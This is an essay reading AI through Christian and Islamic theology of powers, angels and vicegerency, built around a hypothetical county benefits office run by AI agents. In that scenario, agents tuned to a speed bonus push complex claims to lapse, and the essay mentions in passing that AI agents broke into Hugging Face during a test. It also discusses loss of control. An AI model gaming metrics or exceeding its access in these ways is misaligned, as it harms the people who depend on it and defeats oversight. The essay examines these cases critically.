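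In Psalm 82, God sentences a council of such gods to die like mortals. A post on The New Atlantis points out that he condemns them for favoring the wicked and neglecting the destitute, not for rebellion as such. This is awkward for anyone who thinks rule by nonhumans is wrong in itself, because in these texts God places nonhuman rulers over nations and objects when they rule unjustly. A critic of AI could reply that God appointed those rulers and has not appointed an AI, but that would be an objection to the lack of divine appointment, not to the AI being nonhuman.

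### Four accounts of how a power takes over

In *Christ and the Powers* (1953), the Dutch theologian Hendrik Berkhof argued that Paul adapted a Jewish vocabulary for angels to describe the structures of earthly life, such as tradition, morality, justice and public order. God created these structures to serve people by holding society together, but they become tyrannical when people treat them as ultimate. Beck explains in *Christ and the Powers* (2013) that Paul criticizes the church in Colossians 2 for treating human codes of conduct this way. A corrupted structure still preserves society even as it enslaves it. Berkhof thought that the cross had exposed these powers as false gods, and that Christians who see them as merely created things need not be intimidated.

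William Stringfellow was an American lawyer and lay theologian who moved into a Harlem tenement in 1956 to represent poor clients. His neighbors there taught him that the power of death took the form of institutions, including the electricity company, the police, the Mafia and the Department of Welfare, according to a passage quoted in *Liberating Christianity* (2018). In a 1964 book he sorted the powers into institutions, ideologies and images. One example of an image is Marilyn Monroe's public persona, which, as Goroncy notes in *William Stringfellow, Free in Obedience*, outlives the actual woman and possesses her admirers.

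Stringfellow counted the powers among the creatures over which humans were meant to have dominion, and he thought the Fall had reversed the relationship. *Political demons* (Loftin, 2025) identifies three marks of a power in Stringfellow's work. A power operates as if it had a life and will of its own, it rewards its servants with titles while bending them to its purposes, and its only purpose is death. The people at the top are therefore the most thoroughly captured. Stringfellow described them as "in nominal command, but bereft of dominion".

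The Swiss theologian Karl Barth gave the most exact account of the process in lectures between 1959 and 1961 on the words "your kingdom come". As Ernst-Habib (2022) explains in *Lordless! Karl Barth, Politics, and the “Principalities and Powers”*, Barth argued that people begin to live as if God were not their lord, though he still is. Their own abilities then break away from them, as they broke away from God, and become "spirits with a life and activity of their own". Barth called these the *lordless powers*.

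Barth's clearest case is money. People invented it as a convenience and think they possess it, but it can start and stop markets and wars, and they end up as its slaves. In politics, the law ends up protecting the state's power instead of being protected by it. Ideas harden into isms that no one may question. His last group is a mixture of engineering, fashion, sport, amusements and traffic. To illustrate the whole process, he quoted Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't stop it from flooding the house. Unlike the broom and the golem, Barth's powers also tell people what to do.

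Walter Wink, an American biblical scholar, began his three books on the powers expecting to translate them entirely into sociology and psychology, but he found that something was always left over. He came to think that every institution has an inner life as well as an outer form, and that the biblical writers meant both by "powers". He compared this inner life to the spirit of a mob at a soccer match, which comes into being only when the crowd reaches a certain pitch and ends when people go home. While it lasts, it is real enough to make them do things they would never do alone.

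### A benefits office run by agents

Suppose a county office decides claims for disability payments. It has sixty caseworkers and a five-month queue, so the county buys AI agents. One reads the medical evidence, another asks applicants for whatever is missing, a third decides the claim, and a fourth hears first appeals. Within a year the average wait is nine days and six caseworkers remain.

The state pays the county a bonus for a low average processing time. An old rule closes any claim whose paperwork is incomplete after 21 days, and a closed claim counts as finished. The vendor retunes the agents every month to lower the average, and they have become very quick to request more documents in complicated cases, because a claim that lapses on day 21 raises the average less than one that takes three months to decide. The number of claims that lapse has risen from fifty per thousand to two hundred.

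One of them belongs to a woman with a spinal injury whose hospital takes five weeks to send records. She appeals, and the fourth agent correctly finds that the office followed the rule. The director would like to extend the limit to sixty days, but the average would rise and the office would lose the bonus that pays for the agents and the six caseworkers. The official who designed the bonus wanted disabled people to get their money sooner.

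Berkhof would start with the 21-day rule. Someone wrote it so that files would not stay open forever, which helped applicants, and now the office sacrifices applicants to it. He would keep the office and probably the rule, provided that people remembered it was only a rule, but most of the people who might have remembered have left.

Stringfellow would look at the director, who has the title and perhaps an award for cutting waiting times, but can't get a woman with a broken back her money. He would also ask how many applicants had died while their claims lapsed, since he meant the word "death" fairly literally.

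Barth would ask where the agents got their skill. The vendor trained them on eleven years of the caseworkers' own decisions, so the judgment of sixty people now operates apart from them and has authority over the six who remain. Those six must justify in writing any departure from the agents' decisions.

Wink would want to know what the office was like before the agents arrived. His account usefully predicts that if the caseworkers already suspected most applicants of faking, the agents will have learned that suspicion from the files, and a county that buys better software and trains it on the same files will end up with an equally suspicious office. The case also raises a problem that Wink's soccer crowd doesn't, because the suspicion has remained after fifty-four of the caseworkers left.

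Berkhof and Stringfellow would disagree about what to do next. For Berkhof, the powers are fallen rather than evil, and God will eventually reconcile them to himself, as Beck explains in another post on his blog, Experimental Theology. On this view, the office is worth reforming. Loftin thinks Stringfellow also left room for this, but the abstract of *Stringfellow’s Principalities and the Natures of Power* (2025) attributes to him "unredeemable principalities" and a permanent clash with them. On that view, getting the woman a lawyer matters more than reforming the office.

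### What humans made now commands them

Barth and Stringfellow come closest to describing displacement, because both begin with something humans ought to control. Barth begins with human ability itself and Stringfellow with institutions, and in both accounts these come to rule people even if nobody wants that. Berkhof's structures were always meant to surround and guide people, so when they go wrong they take God's place more than humanity's. For Wink, an institution's inner life can be healthy or sick, and a healthy institution might still rule people.

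In Barth's account, the wrong begins as overreach, when people set themselves up as their own masters. It becomes usurpation, since he says the lordless powers rule *per nefas*, through wrong. He calls the disorder humanity's guilt as well as its plight.

Barth's account of the powers fits AI badly in one respect. He insisted that they have only a "pseudo-objective reality", that people can speak of them only in consciously mythological terms, and that Christians should meet them with "resolute unbelief". Unbelief works well against an ideology, which consists largely of people believing it, and even against money if enough people stop believing in it at once. But an AI agent with access to the payment system will close a claim whether or not the applicant believes in it. Barth could reply that he was asking people to deny the agent's authority, not its existence. Even so, an applicant who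 denies its authority still doesn't get the money she needs for rent.

### A being or a structure?

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and convert to Eastern Orthodoxy, has taken this kind of language about AI further than most. In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, he noted that many AI developers feel responsible for ushering a new form of intelligence into the world, and he asked whom they were ushering in. He answered that the machines are becoming a body, with the internet as its nervous system and a mind that people build by pouring their own minds into it all day. He wrote that nobody has to consent to this or even know about it.

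Kingsnorth repeats the claim about the body in his book *Against the Machine* (2025), but he also defines the Machine there as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance", which is much nearer to Ellul's concept of technique. Charles Carman quotes both passages in *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, in The New Atlantis, and complains that some of Kingsnorth's grand claims are too vague to be right or wrong. Sayers (2025) pressed him on the point in an interview for *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*. Kingsnorth stood by his claim that a mind is developing, but did not know whether it was the Antichrist, a man, something demonic or something humans could create. He said he was reporting an intuition and not trying to prove anything.

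Readers have taken him both ways. Wayfare's review *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* treats the Machine as a system, not a person, and quotes Ephesians 6:12 in support. But in Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*, Casey Shutt, an Oklahoma pastor, uses the same verse to argue that a spiritual intelligence may be using AI, even if AI has no intelligence of its own. He concedes that nobody is likely to find out before the end of the world, but he offers two signs. AI's developers have nightmares about it, and most fears about AI involve deception, the specialty of the "Father of Lies". Both signs are weak, because people who think their product might kill everyone have reason enough for nightmares, and students were deceiving teachers with other people's essays long before chatbots.

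Anglican Ink's *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025) excerpts an essay by a writer who taught a course on angels, demons and AI. The writer thinks old accounts of how demons manipulate people can help explain how AI influences human minds, but does not call AI a demon.

Most of the other recent pieces treat AI as a structure or an idol. The Washington Stand's *Souls in the Algorithm* (2026) calls it a "formation system" because, unlike a hammer, it shapes what people see and want. *Christian Political Theology, Algorithmic Power, and Algorithmic Possibilities* (2026), a paper for the American Academy of Religion, argues that technologists exercise power through algorithms that imitate God's omniscience and omnipotence, and that democracies lose the means to hold anyone accountable for the harm. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, religionprof (2026) worries less about AI rebelling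 than about people treating the work of their own hands as divine. Karlson's *Why AI Needs Limits* (2026) applies Barth's illustration of the sorcerer's apprentice to people who build AI agents without knowing how to control them.

Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* dissents. It acknowledges the fears of idolatry and demons but calls AI a divine gift for filling and subduing the earth, a gift that, on this view, the benefits office has misused.

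The two readings lead to different remedies. If the trouble is a demon, people should presumably pray and keep away, whereas they can reform a structure by changing the bonus. Kingsnorth recommends *ascesis*, or self-denial, which for him means no smartphone and no AI. That is an admirable choice, and one he can make as a novelist with a smallholding. But the woman with the spinal injury never chose to use AI, and she can't give it up without giving up her claim.

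### Do the texts support a structural reading?

Peter O'Brien, an Australian New Testament scholar, thought the structural reading was suspiciously convenient. Modern theologians were embarrassed that the New Testament said so much about demons and so little about social structures, and reading the demons as social structures solved both problems. O'Brien (1982), in *Principalities and Powers and their Relationship to Structures*, objects that all three main passages on the powers in Ephesians place them "in the heavenly places", which does not fit earthly institutions such as governments and welfare departments. Ephesians 6 also mentions the devil twice. G. B. Caird and Markus Barth, Karl Barth's son, had favored the structural reading but moved toward reading the powers as spiritual beings when they wrote commentaries on the letter.

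This counts strongly against Berkhof, who said it made little difference whether Paul thought of the powers as personal. It counts less against Wink, whose trilogy came later, because he agrees that the powers are heavenly but says they are earthly as well. Colossians 1:16 gives him some support by listing thrones and rulers among things "visible and invisible".

But Wink's spirits are the inner life of institutions and can't act apart from them. The prince of Persia in Daniel 10 blocks a messenger's way for three weeks and fights an angel, which is hard to explain if he is only the inner life of an empire. I think Wink is roughly right about the vocabulary but misreads the stories. He can still say that, for modern readers, the powers amount to the inner life of institutions, as long as he doesn't also claim that Daniel's author thought so.

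The defeat matters less to the argument about AI than it seems, because O'Brien himself accepts that political, judicial and economic structures can become demonic. The state is God's servant in Romans 13 but the devil's ally in Revelation 13. O'Brien denies that the structure and the demon are the same thing, but someone making the argument about AI can leave that question open.

### Is "power" more than a name for bad management?

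Sociology and economics can explain the benefits office without a demon. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials come to treat rules as ends in themselves, and economists have long known that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target. Together these explain all two hundred lapsed claims. Wink would say that sociology leaves something out, but people who study organizations also study their culture, including the kind that makes caseworkers suspicious. The New Atlantis post describes Wink's later "Domination System" as nearly identical to Michel Foucault's idea of power spread so subtly through society that it has no center, an idea that doesn't involve angels.

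O'Brien adds that anyone who identifies the powers with structures can't explain why structures don't always become tyrannical. Berkhof answers that structures are fallen but still do some good. That is true of most institutions, so it doesn't help anyone predict which one will go wrong next. Someone could predict that by examining an institution's incentives, such as its bonus scheme.

The better defense is that "power" was always mainly a judgment about rank and loyalty, not an explanation. The director can learn from Merton's theory that her office is missing its purpose, but not that the office has no right to her obedience, or that she has ranked a number above a person whom God put in charge of the earth. Although those judgments depend on a theology she may not share, they are what the theologians have to add, and someone could accept all of Merton's theory and still need them.

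### Who answers for the lapsed claims?

Talk of powers can sound like an excuse. O'Brien warns that blaming structures tends to take responsibility away from the people who have it. Stringfellow gives some support to that worry when he calls the leader "the most poignant victim" of the demonic in America, a description that a vendor's lawyer could use in the vendor's defense. Kingsnorth is open to the same suspicion. *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025), a review, quotes his view that the West's decline is "not a matter of the wrong people being in charge".

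Loftin replies, on Stringfellow's behalf, that nobody stands apart from the powers, so "their guilt is our guilt". Barth's pairing of guilt and plight has the same effect. Both arguments remove the alibi, but if everyone is guilty of the lapsed claims, a taxpayer who has never heard of the office is as guilty as the director who signs its monthly report.

A reader who commented on the New Atlantis post made a better point. This reader wrote that people love to push their moral responsibility into a system, but "Powers cannot repent. Humans exercising power can." On this view, calling an institution a power is a reason to look for the people who can still act. The director didn't design the bonus and can't repair it, but she could publish the number of lapsed claims, or put a caseworker back on appeals and let the average rise. She might well lose her job for it. Stringfellow would have thought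 her freer without the job, because he looked for freedom among people in conflict with the established order.

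## Angels as created minds above humans

Jews, Christians and Muslims have long believed in creatures more intelligent than humans. On the traditional view, angels already existed when God made Adam, and God still gave humans charge of the fish, the birds and the cattle. This is relevant to the fear that superhuman AI would end human rule simply by being superhuman, because in these traditions more intelligent creatures have existed for as long as humans have ruled.

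Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Dominican friar, gives the most detailed account of angelic minds. His *Summa Theologiae* is a theology textbook organized as numbered questions, each with objections and replies, and many of the questions are about angels.

### Minds without bodies

For Aquinas, an angel is an intellect without a body. In *Question 50. The substance of the angels absolutely considered*, on New Advent, he argues that God creates by intellect and will, so a universe that resembles its maker must contain creatures with intellects. He adds that understanding can't be a bodily act, since a body is confined to one place and time. He also holds that angels can't decay because they have no matter, and that they vastly outnumber material things because God makes more of whatever is more perfect.

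Humans learn by moving from one known thing to the next, but according to *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, an angel who grasps a principle sees at once everything that follows from it. A student who has learned Euclid's axioms still has weeks of work before she reaches Pythagoras's theorem, whereas an angel would see the theorem in the axioms. When Aquinas calls humans "rational", he is partly describing a limitation, since he thinks they reason because their intellectual light is feeble.

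Aquinas thinks angels are more fully in God's image than humans are. In New Advent's *Question 93. The end or term of the production of man*, he places the image chiefly in the intellect, and angels have the better intellect. Humans are more like God in some secondary respects. For instance, humans come from humans, as God the Son comes from God the Father. But he says these likenesses count only in a creature that already has an intellect, because otherwise animals would be in God's image too. His account therefore doesn't support basing human dignity on being the most intelligent thing God made.

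### What the angels govern

Aquinas sorts the angels into nine orders, following an anonymous author of about the fifth century known as Dionysius. *Of The Angelic Degrees Of Hierarchies And Orders* compares the orders to the judges, soldiers and farm laborers of a city, who differ by the work they do. One order presides over peoples and kingdoms, as the prince of Persia does in the Book of Daniel. The lowest order carries messages, and even its members rank above the highest human.

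Angels also govern the whole physical world, as a king's power governs a bailiff's. Aquinas explains in New Advent's *Question 110. How angels act on bodies* that they can't reshape matter at will, but they can produce effects by moving things from place to place, as a cook produces a dish by regulating the fire. Human rule over animals therefore ranks fairly low in a much larger government, most of which humans never see.

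In New Advent's *Question 113. The guardianship of the good angels*, Aquinas says that each person has a guardian angel from birth. He reasons that people know the general principles of right and wrong but apply them badly to particular cases, and that their feelings pull them off course. God therefore gives them a guide, as one would for travelers on a dangerous road.

According to *The Action Of The Angels On Man*, an angel guiding a person can put ideas before her mind, work on her imagination and stir her feelings, but only God can change her will from within. She remains free to refuse the angel's guidance, and if she comes to ruin, Aquinas blames her and not the angel.

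### Higher in rank, without the rule

Psalm 8 asks why God cares about humans, then praises him for making them a little lower than *elohim* and putting sheep and oxen under their feet. The Hebrew word can mean God or heavenly beings, and the ancient Greek translators chose "angels". In their version, God gives humans rule over the animals even though humans rank below angels.

The New Testament letter to the Hebrews describes angels as spirits whom God sends to serve the people who will inherit salvation (1:14), so the higher creature works for the lower one. The writer then denies that God has put the world to come under angels, and quotes Psalm 8 in support (2:5-9). The writer concedes that we do not yet see everything under human control, but says that we do see Jesus, whom God made lower than the angels and has now crowned. A phrase in the Greek version of the psalm can mean either "a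 little" or "for a little while", which allows the writer to treat the lower rank as temporary.

Hebrews is less reassuring about the present than it first appears, because it speaks of the world to come, and angels could be running this one. In its account, humans recover their rule through Christ rather than through anything they do about a rival.

Paul's remark in 1 Corinthians 6:3 applies more directly to the present. Members of the church in Corinth were suing each other in the city's courts, and Paul asks why, if they will one day judge angels, they can't settle ordinary disputes themselves. Some readers think he means only fallen angels. Either way, he treats their future authority over better minds as a reason to keep making small decisions themselves now. The city's judges probably knew more law than anyone in the church, but Paul doesn't accept that as an excuse. He would presumably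 have wanted the council with the budgeting software to write its own budget for the same reason.

Christians disagree about how far humans will rise. Mere Orthodoxy's *Augustine AI and the Demon Heuristic* has Christians already ranking above the heavenly beings, who are now their "rightful inferiors" though still owed respect. Aquinas is more cautious. He holds that humans will always be below angels by nature, though God's grace can raise them to equal glory. (In the Qur'an, God tells the angels to bow to Adam.)

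### Does a better mind have a right to govern?

These texts support the argument that an AI could surpass every human at every task and still have no right to rule them. Superior intellect does not by itself give a right to govern. That right comes from being appointed by someone entitled to give it, and nobody has shown that God has appointed an AI.

Aquinas gives an example of ability without authority in *The Ordering Of The Bad Angels*. Angels of every rank fell and became demons, so some demons are naturally more powerful than some good angels. A weaker good angel still has authority over a stronger demon because the angel holds to God's justice.

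He also thinks that God appoints angels to their work. In *The Mission Of The Angels*, they act on the physical world at God's command and by his authority. God puts one angel over animals and another over plants, but he denies that either is better suited to its post, since the least of the angels could do both jobs. He attributes the division to God's wisdom, which "places different rulers over different things".

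But Aquinas gives critics of AI rule less support than these passages suggest. In *Of The Mastership Belonging To Man In The State Of Innocence*, one reason he gives for human rule over animals is that God always governs lower things through higher ones. On that principle, superiority is a very good guide to whom God will appoint, and the demons are an exception because they are wicked. He also believes that if Adam and Eve had never sinned, people with more knowledge and virtue would have directed the rest, for the good of those they directed or for the common good. An AI both wiser and better than humans would have a fair claim to rule on these principles, so a critic of that claim would need to rely more on Hebrews than on Aquinas.

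The claim that no one has shown AI to be appointed by God could also count against human governments, since no prophet named most of them either. Paul tells the Romans that the existing authorities come from God (13:1). If that covers whoever holds power, it would cover an AI government once it took power.

A critic could reply that God gave the earth to humans in common, and that councils are one of the ways they manage it together. An AI could get a share in that work only from humans, who can give it only the kind of authority a bailiff has, which the king can take back. The council's software had that kind of authority for its first two years. By the sixth year nobody at city hall could dismiss it, although no one had ever given it the right to rule.

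### A guide in Eden

The example of angels also supports the opposite conclusion. If God has wiser creatures guide people, then guidance by a wiser creature can't be wrong in itself.

Aquinas holds that Adam had a guardian angel even before the Fall, so people do not need such guidance only because they are sinners. Everything within Adam was in good order, but demons threatened him from outside, "as was proved by the event". In the best condition humans have ever enjoyed, Adam ruled the animals and had an angel to advise him, and Aquinas sees no conflict between the two. On this view, the couple in Genesis 3 listened to the serpent when they had better advice available.

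This makes it hard to argue that taking direction from a nonhuman is degrading. It also supports the case for Dorobantu's AI, which might look after creation better than humans have. A supporter of the council's software could use Aquinas's reasoning almost unchanged, because the council members all know that a city should pay its debts and look after its poor, but are bad at applying both principles to this year's figures.

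The supporter would have more trouble with how the guidance works. A guardian angel can't compel anyone to follow its guidance, and its job ends when the person's earthly life does. Aquinas does say that angels administer human affairs, which sounds more like government, but he expects this work to end too. After the Last Judgment the angels will keep their ranks but no longer lead others to salvation, just as soldiers have different duties in a battle and in the victory parade. The council, by contrast, depended more on its software every year, and nobody had planned for that to end.

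Angels are a poor model where consent is concerned. People can't choose or dismiss their guardian angels, and Aquinas says that people don't always know when an angel is enlightening them. If a company worked on its customers' feelings and imaginations without telling them, most people would call it manipulation. Aquinas can accept this from angels because he believes they are good.

### What Aquinas could assume about angels

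According to *Of The Perfection Of The Angels In The Order Of Grace*, the good angels cannot sin because they see God, who is goodness itself, and no one can want to turn away from goodness as such. Each angel earned this vision with a single act of love at the beginning, and its state has been fixed ever since. The good angels don't make mistakes either, because whenever they judge a thing, they consider what God may intend for it.

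No one can offer a guarantee like that for AI. Developers can test a model ten thousand times and still not know what it will do next time, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. At best, an AI is like a decent human official, who is probably good but still needs supervision. Without the guarantee, nothing justifies guidance that people can neither notice nor refuse.

AI also differs from angels in that humans made it, which affects whether it can be given authority over people. God can put an angel over a person because he made both, but a company makes only the AI. The company never had authority over the people the AI is supposed to guide, so it has none to pass on. But a created thing doesn't have to stay below its maker forever. Elderly parents, for example, may be wise to let one of their children manage their bank account.

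It is also possible that AI doesn't belong in the same class as angels. In *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Jagannathan (2024) describes an undergraduate seminar he taught on the subject at a secular university. He was skeptical about AI but worried that he might simply be prejudiced in favor of creatures like himself. Thinking about angels helped him address that worry, because for Aquinas an angel has no body or brain and is still more intelligent than any human, so flesh can't be what makes something a mind.

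Jagannathan takes from Aquinas the idea that a mind understands what things are and has a will that sets its own purposes. He thinks that large language models have neither this understanding nor such a will. In his view, a model's output is no more speech than an echo in a cave is the speech of rocks. He does notice one resemblance between models and angels, since Aquinas held that angels don't talk to people but only produce sounds like speech so that humans can grasp what they mean.

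Some of this is out of date. Jagannathan wrote that nothing a chatbot does is truly discursive, meaning that it doesn't reason from one point to another. Models in 2026 work through hard problems in long sequences of steps, trying approaches and backtracking, which makes them less like angels and more like people. "Merely synthesizes our representations" is also an odd description of a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could still maintain that the model had no purpose of its own in doing so, and the proof wouldn't refute that.

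On Aquinas's account, whether humans have dominion over AI depends on whether it has an intellect. He takes dominion over "all creatures" to cover only those not made in God's image, which is why Adam had no mastery over angels, and he thinks every creature with an intellect is in God's image. If AI has no intellect, it counts as an inanimate thing, which humans rule by using it "without hindrance", and it outranks no one, however well it performs. If AI has an intellect, the grant of dominion in Genesis doesn't cover it, and the evangelical leaders who put every form of technology under human dominion in 2019 were wrong about AI. The AI still wouldn't have a right to rule humans, but humans would need some other basis for ruling it.

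### The angels who fell

Aquinas's demons lost God's friendship but kept their natural abilities. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, he argues that the first of them wanted to rule others and "not to have one's own will ruled by any superior". It can't have wanted to equal God in goodness, he argues, because such a mind would never have had that thought.

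That is usurpation, and it is close to what the UN's scientific panel means by loss of control. An AI could fit this description without feeling pride. The owners of an AI company could also fit it, and they can feel pride.

Demons are also a warning against the hope people sometimes have that an AI will become good by becoming intelligent enough. Aquinas says demons are never deceived about the natural properties of things, but they make mistakes about what depends on God. A demon looking at a dead man, for example, may conclude that he will not rise again. Greater intelligence wouldn't prevent this error, because its cause is a will that has turned away from God. Demons are a counterexample for anyone who believes in them, and even for those who don't, they are a coherent picture of a mind that knows nearly everything without being made good by that knowledge.

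### Is AI demonic?

Some Christians think AI involves actual demons. RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025) reports that Rod Dreher, a conservative Christian author, believes chatbots connect people to them. In 2023 Dreher discussed a video in which a father described his son's conversation with a chatbot. The son asked whether it was a disembodied spirit, and it eventually told him that it was a demon and a child of Satan, but a nice one. Coyne's *AI and the devil* (2025) finds believers rejecting language models for much the same reasons they reject séances, and cites a blogger, James Hirsen, who calls AI a "digital Ouija board".

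The Catholic writer Kosloski (2025), in *Could AI Become Possessed by a Demon?*, answers that only humans can be possessed, although spirits could use any material object for their purposes. Aquinas's theory would allow spirits to use a computer, since his angels and demons can move matter and a computer depends on very small movements. But it would also allow them to use radios and other machines, so it gives no reason to suspect chatbots in particular. Dreher's example doesn't either, because chatbots tend to go along with whatever story the user seems to be telling, and a deceiving spirit would have little reason to identify itself.

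Other writers use demons mainly as a comparison, with better results. Seen & Unseen's *Are AI chatbots actually demons in disguise?* says early Christian thinkers saw demons as makers of illusions, and connects this with a Stanford study in which chatbots gave dangerous responses. First Things' *Demons and ChatGPT* says demons offer signs that mean nothing in themselves, but people find meaning in them because of what they already want. In the same way, a chatbot that seems to know and comfort someone gains an "aura of authority".

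This bears on the argument about appointment, because a chatbot with that aura gets its authority only from the person who trusts it. In *On the Wickedness of Demons*, Aquinas says that demons fake an appointment of their own by assigning one another to attack people, in imitation of the way God assigns angels to help people.

Jagannathan (2025) wrote about his seminar again in a second essay, *Demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, in *Cultured Opinion*. He doesn't find a world of constant warfare with demons plausible, but he thinks possession is a good model for losing control of one's own actions. If a demon made a woman see something that wasn't there, her next act would be her own, because she chose it, and also not her own, because the demon had tampered with what she was choosing from. He believes that smartphones, social media and AI are doing this to whole societies with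 no hostile mind behind them, and that one might call it demonic "in a poetical mood".

He is less persuasive when he says that the problem of aligning AI interests him as a science fiction fan, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten months later. But he is candid about the milder danger, saying that he might give in and let a machine grade his students' essays if he knew for certain that AI had written most of them. That would be abdication, though for an understandable reason. Aquinas would not have called it possession, because nothing would have forced the professor's will.

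## The Qur'anic trust: humans as khalifa and the rise of AI

In the Qur'an, as in Aquinas, angels already exist when God gives humans their place on earth, but the Qur'an's angels object. Muslims who ask whether AI could take that place often start from this scene, or from a verse about a trust that humans accepted after the mountains had refused it. Much of the interpretation depends on the Arabic word *khalifa*, which can mean someone who comes after another or someone who acts on another's behalf (a vicegerent).

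### The angels' objection

In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is placing a khalifa on the earth. They ask why he would put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him and declare him holy. He answers that he knows what they do not.

God then teaches Adam the names of all things. He shows the things to the angels and asks for their names, and the angels admit they know only what he has taught them. After Adam gives the names, God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and all do except Iblis, the Qur'an's Satan, who is too proud (2:34). In another telling, Iblis says he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay (7:12).

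God never denies that humans will shed blood, but he still chooses them as khalifa over the angels, who object that they behave better. Dorobantu's competent AI would be in roughly the angels' position, so believers have a reason to object to rule by AI even if it governs well.

The lesson about the names doesn't seem to weaken that reason, because God announces Adam's appointment before teaching him anything. The knowledge therefore looks more like preparation for the post than the basis for it. If Adam had been appointed for knowing more than the angels, a machine that knows more than his descendants could have a claim to the post.

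Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a Persian theologian who died in 1210, warned against reading too much into the scene. He thought that only the angels assigned to the earth bowed to Adam, and that Adam was appointed only over the earth, which is small compared with the heavens. Most theologians of his school ranked prophets and righteous people above the angels, but in his last major work he ranked the angels higher. In his view, as in Psalm 8, humans hold their office even though they rank below the angels.

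Iblis infers his rank from what he is made of. An AI that refused human direction because it ran on better hardware would be making the same mistake. Humans might also make it if they rejected an AI only because it was silicon and they were flesh. However, God directly commanded Iblis to bow and has given humans no such command about machines.

Iblis also does not gain the power to rule anyone. In 14:22, Satan tells his followers on the Day of Judgment that he had no authority over them. He only called, and they answered, so they should blame themselves. Satan is describing an abdication that he benefited from, and his account is blunter than anything the serpent says in Genesis.

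### A trust that the mountains refused

In Qur'an 33:72, God offers the trust, or *amana*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, but they are afraid of it and decline. The human being accepts it and is described as unjust and ignorant. Commentators have usually understood the trust as the responsibility to obey God, with reward for keeping it and punishment for failing.

Genesis has God give humans rule without asking whether they want it, but in the Qur'an God offers a trust that others refuse and humans accept. Humans have therefore consented to their charge, though no living person remembers doing so. This makes giving it up harder to excuse, because they would be breaking an undertaking as well as neglecting a duty.

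Other verses say that God has subjected to humans whatever is in the heavens and on the earth (31:20, 45:13). This wording covers everything, including machines, which the list in Genesis does not mention. In *The Feasibility and Challenges of Achieving Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Rezaee, Saatchi and colleagues (2025) take "subjecting" to mean that humans may think about, explore and change things.

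Yet the Qur'an also says that God subjected the sun and moon to humans (14:33), who benefit from them without controlling them. An AI that ran the world for human benefit could serve people in the same way, so these verses don't settle who should be in charge.

### Successor or vicegerent?

The root of "khalifa" relates to coming after. Al-Tabari, who died in 923, collected the opinions of earlier authorities on verse 2:30. Some said that the jinn, beings made of fire, had lived on earth first and fought until God had them driven out, and that Adam succeeded them. Others said that each human generation succeeds the last. Islam.wiki, a reference site, concludes from al-Tabari's discussion that the word's primary sense is someone who takes another's place, without delegated divine authority.

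Al-Tabari also passed on a report closer to the idea of a vicegerent, in which God wants someone to judge among his creatures on his behalf. But the report limits the title to Adam and those who obey God and judge justly, and excludes people who spread corruption and shed blood.

*Interpretation of the word "Khalīfa" in the Qur'anic interpretations*, a study of commentaries from the second to the sixth Islamic centuries, finds that most of them describe humans as successors to jinn or angels. The meaning mattered politically because "khalifa" was also the title of the caliph, the ruler of the Muslim community. IQSA's *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah* reports the historian Wadad al-Qadi's finding that early commentators mostly applied the verse to Adam and made little effort to use it to support the Umayyad caliphs. *The Caliphate of Adam* (Liew 2016) traces how the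 commentators' terms shifted over the next few centuries and argues for reading the commentators alongside theologians' and lawyers' writing on the caliphate.

Ibn Taymiyya, who died in 1328, denied that God could have a khalifa. A khalifa stands in for someone who is away, as the men whom the Prophet left in charge of Medina did when he traveled, and God is never away. Ibn Taymiyya thought that God could instead be a khalifa for humans, and cited a traveler's prayer that asks God to be the khalifa over the family left at home. His student Ibn Kathir read 2:30 as describing people who succeed each other "generation after generation". Rabbani, a modern scholar, quotes this gloss when he tells a questioner that man is not God's deputy.

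Ibn Arabi, an Andalusian mystic who died in 1240, gave the word khalifa a far greater meaning. As Mamat and Hasbullah (2020) explain, he understood the divine image in humans through the idea of a mirror and the figure of the Perfect Man. In *The Bezels of Wisdom*, he compares this figure to the seal on a king's treasury and holds that God preserves the world as long as a perfect human remains in it. Most people are not perfect humans, and so are not khalifas in his full sense.

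The idea that every human is God's vicegerent, with a mission to run the earth, became common much later. According to the Madrasa Discourses lecture page *1.4.9 Islamic Vicegerency*, humanity's role in the world was a marginal question in medieval Muslim thought and became pressing when Muslims needed a new framework for modern life. Twentieth-century Islamist thinkers such as Abul A'la Maududi and Sayyid Qutb built a political theology on human vicegerency.

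Jaafar Sheikh Idris, a Sudanese philosopher who died in 2025, thought they had claimed more than the text allows. According to Islam.wiki's *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, he argued that the Qur'an reserves sovereignty for God and calls humans servants, who hold the earth as trustees but don't own it and can't change the terms of the trust.

Sarra Tlili, a scholar of the Qur'an, argues in *An Excerpt from Animals in the Qur'an* (2015) that "God's vicegerent" has been the overwhelming reading of khalifa for only about 150 years, and that it puts humans suspiciously close to God. One translator rendered the word as "a temporary god". She argues that a creature's standing depends on whether it worships and obeys God, and she connects the modern inflation of human status with the damage Muslims have done to nature. Muslim environmentalists don't all agree. Murad observes in *Vicegerency and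 Nature* that one of their main slogans is the claim that humanity is God's vicegerent "and thus the steward of nature".

### What an AI government would take away

These readings have very different implications for displacement by AI. If every human is God's vicegerent, as Maududi held, an AI government would usurp that office even if humans had agreed to it, because God never appointed the AI.

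If humans merely succeeded the jinn, their rule is temporary too. The jinn lost theirs for fighting, and the angels predicted that humans would also fight. In 6:133, the Qur'an warns that God could remove people and bring after them "whatever He wills". Commentators usually take this to mean other people, but the Arabic uses the word for "what" rather than "who". A pessimist could see AI as the next successor. But God does the replacing in that verse, so it doesn't permit anyone to arrange a replacement on his behalf.

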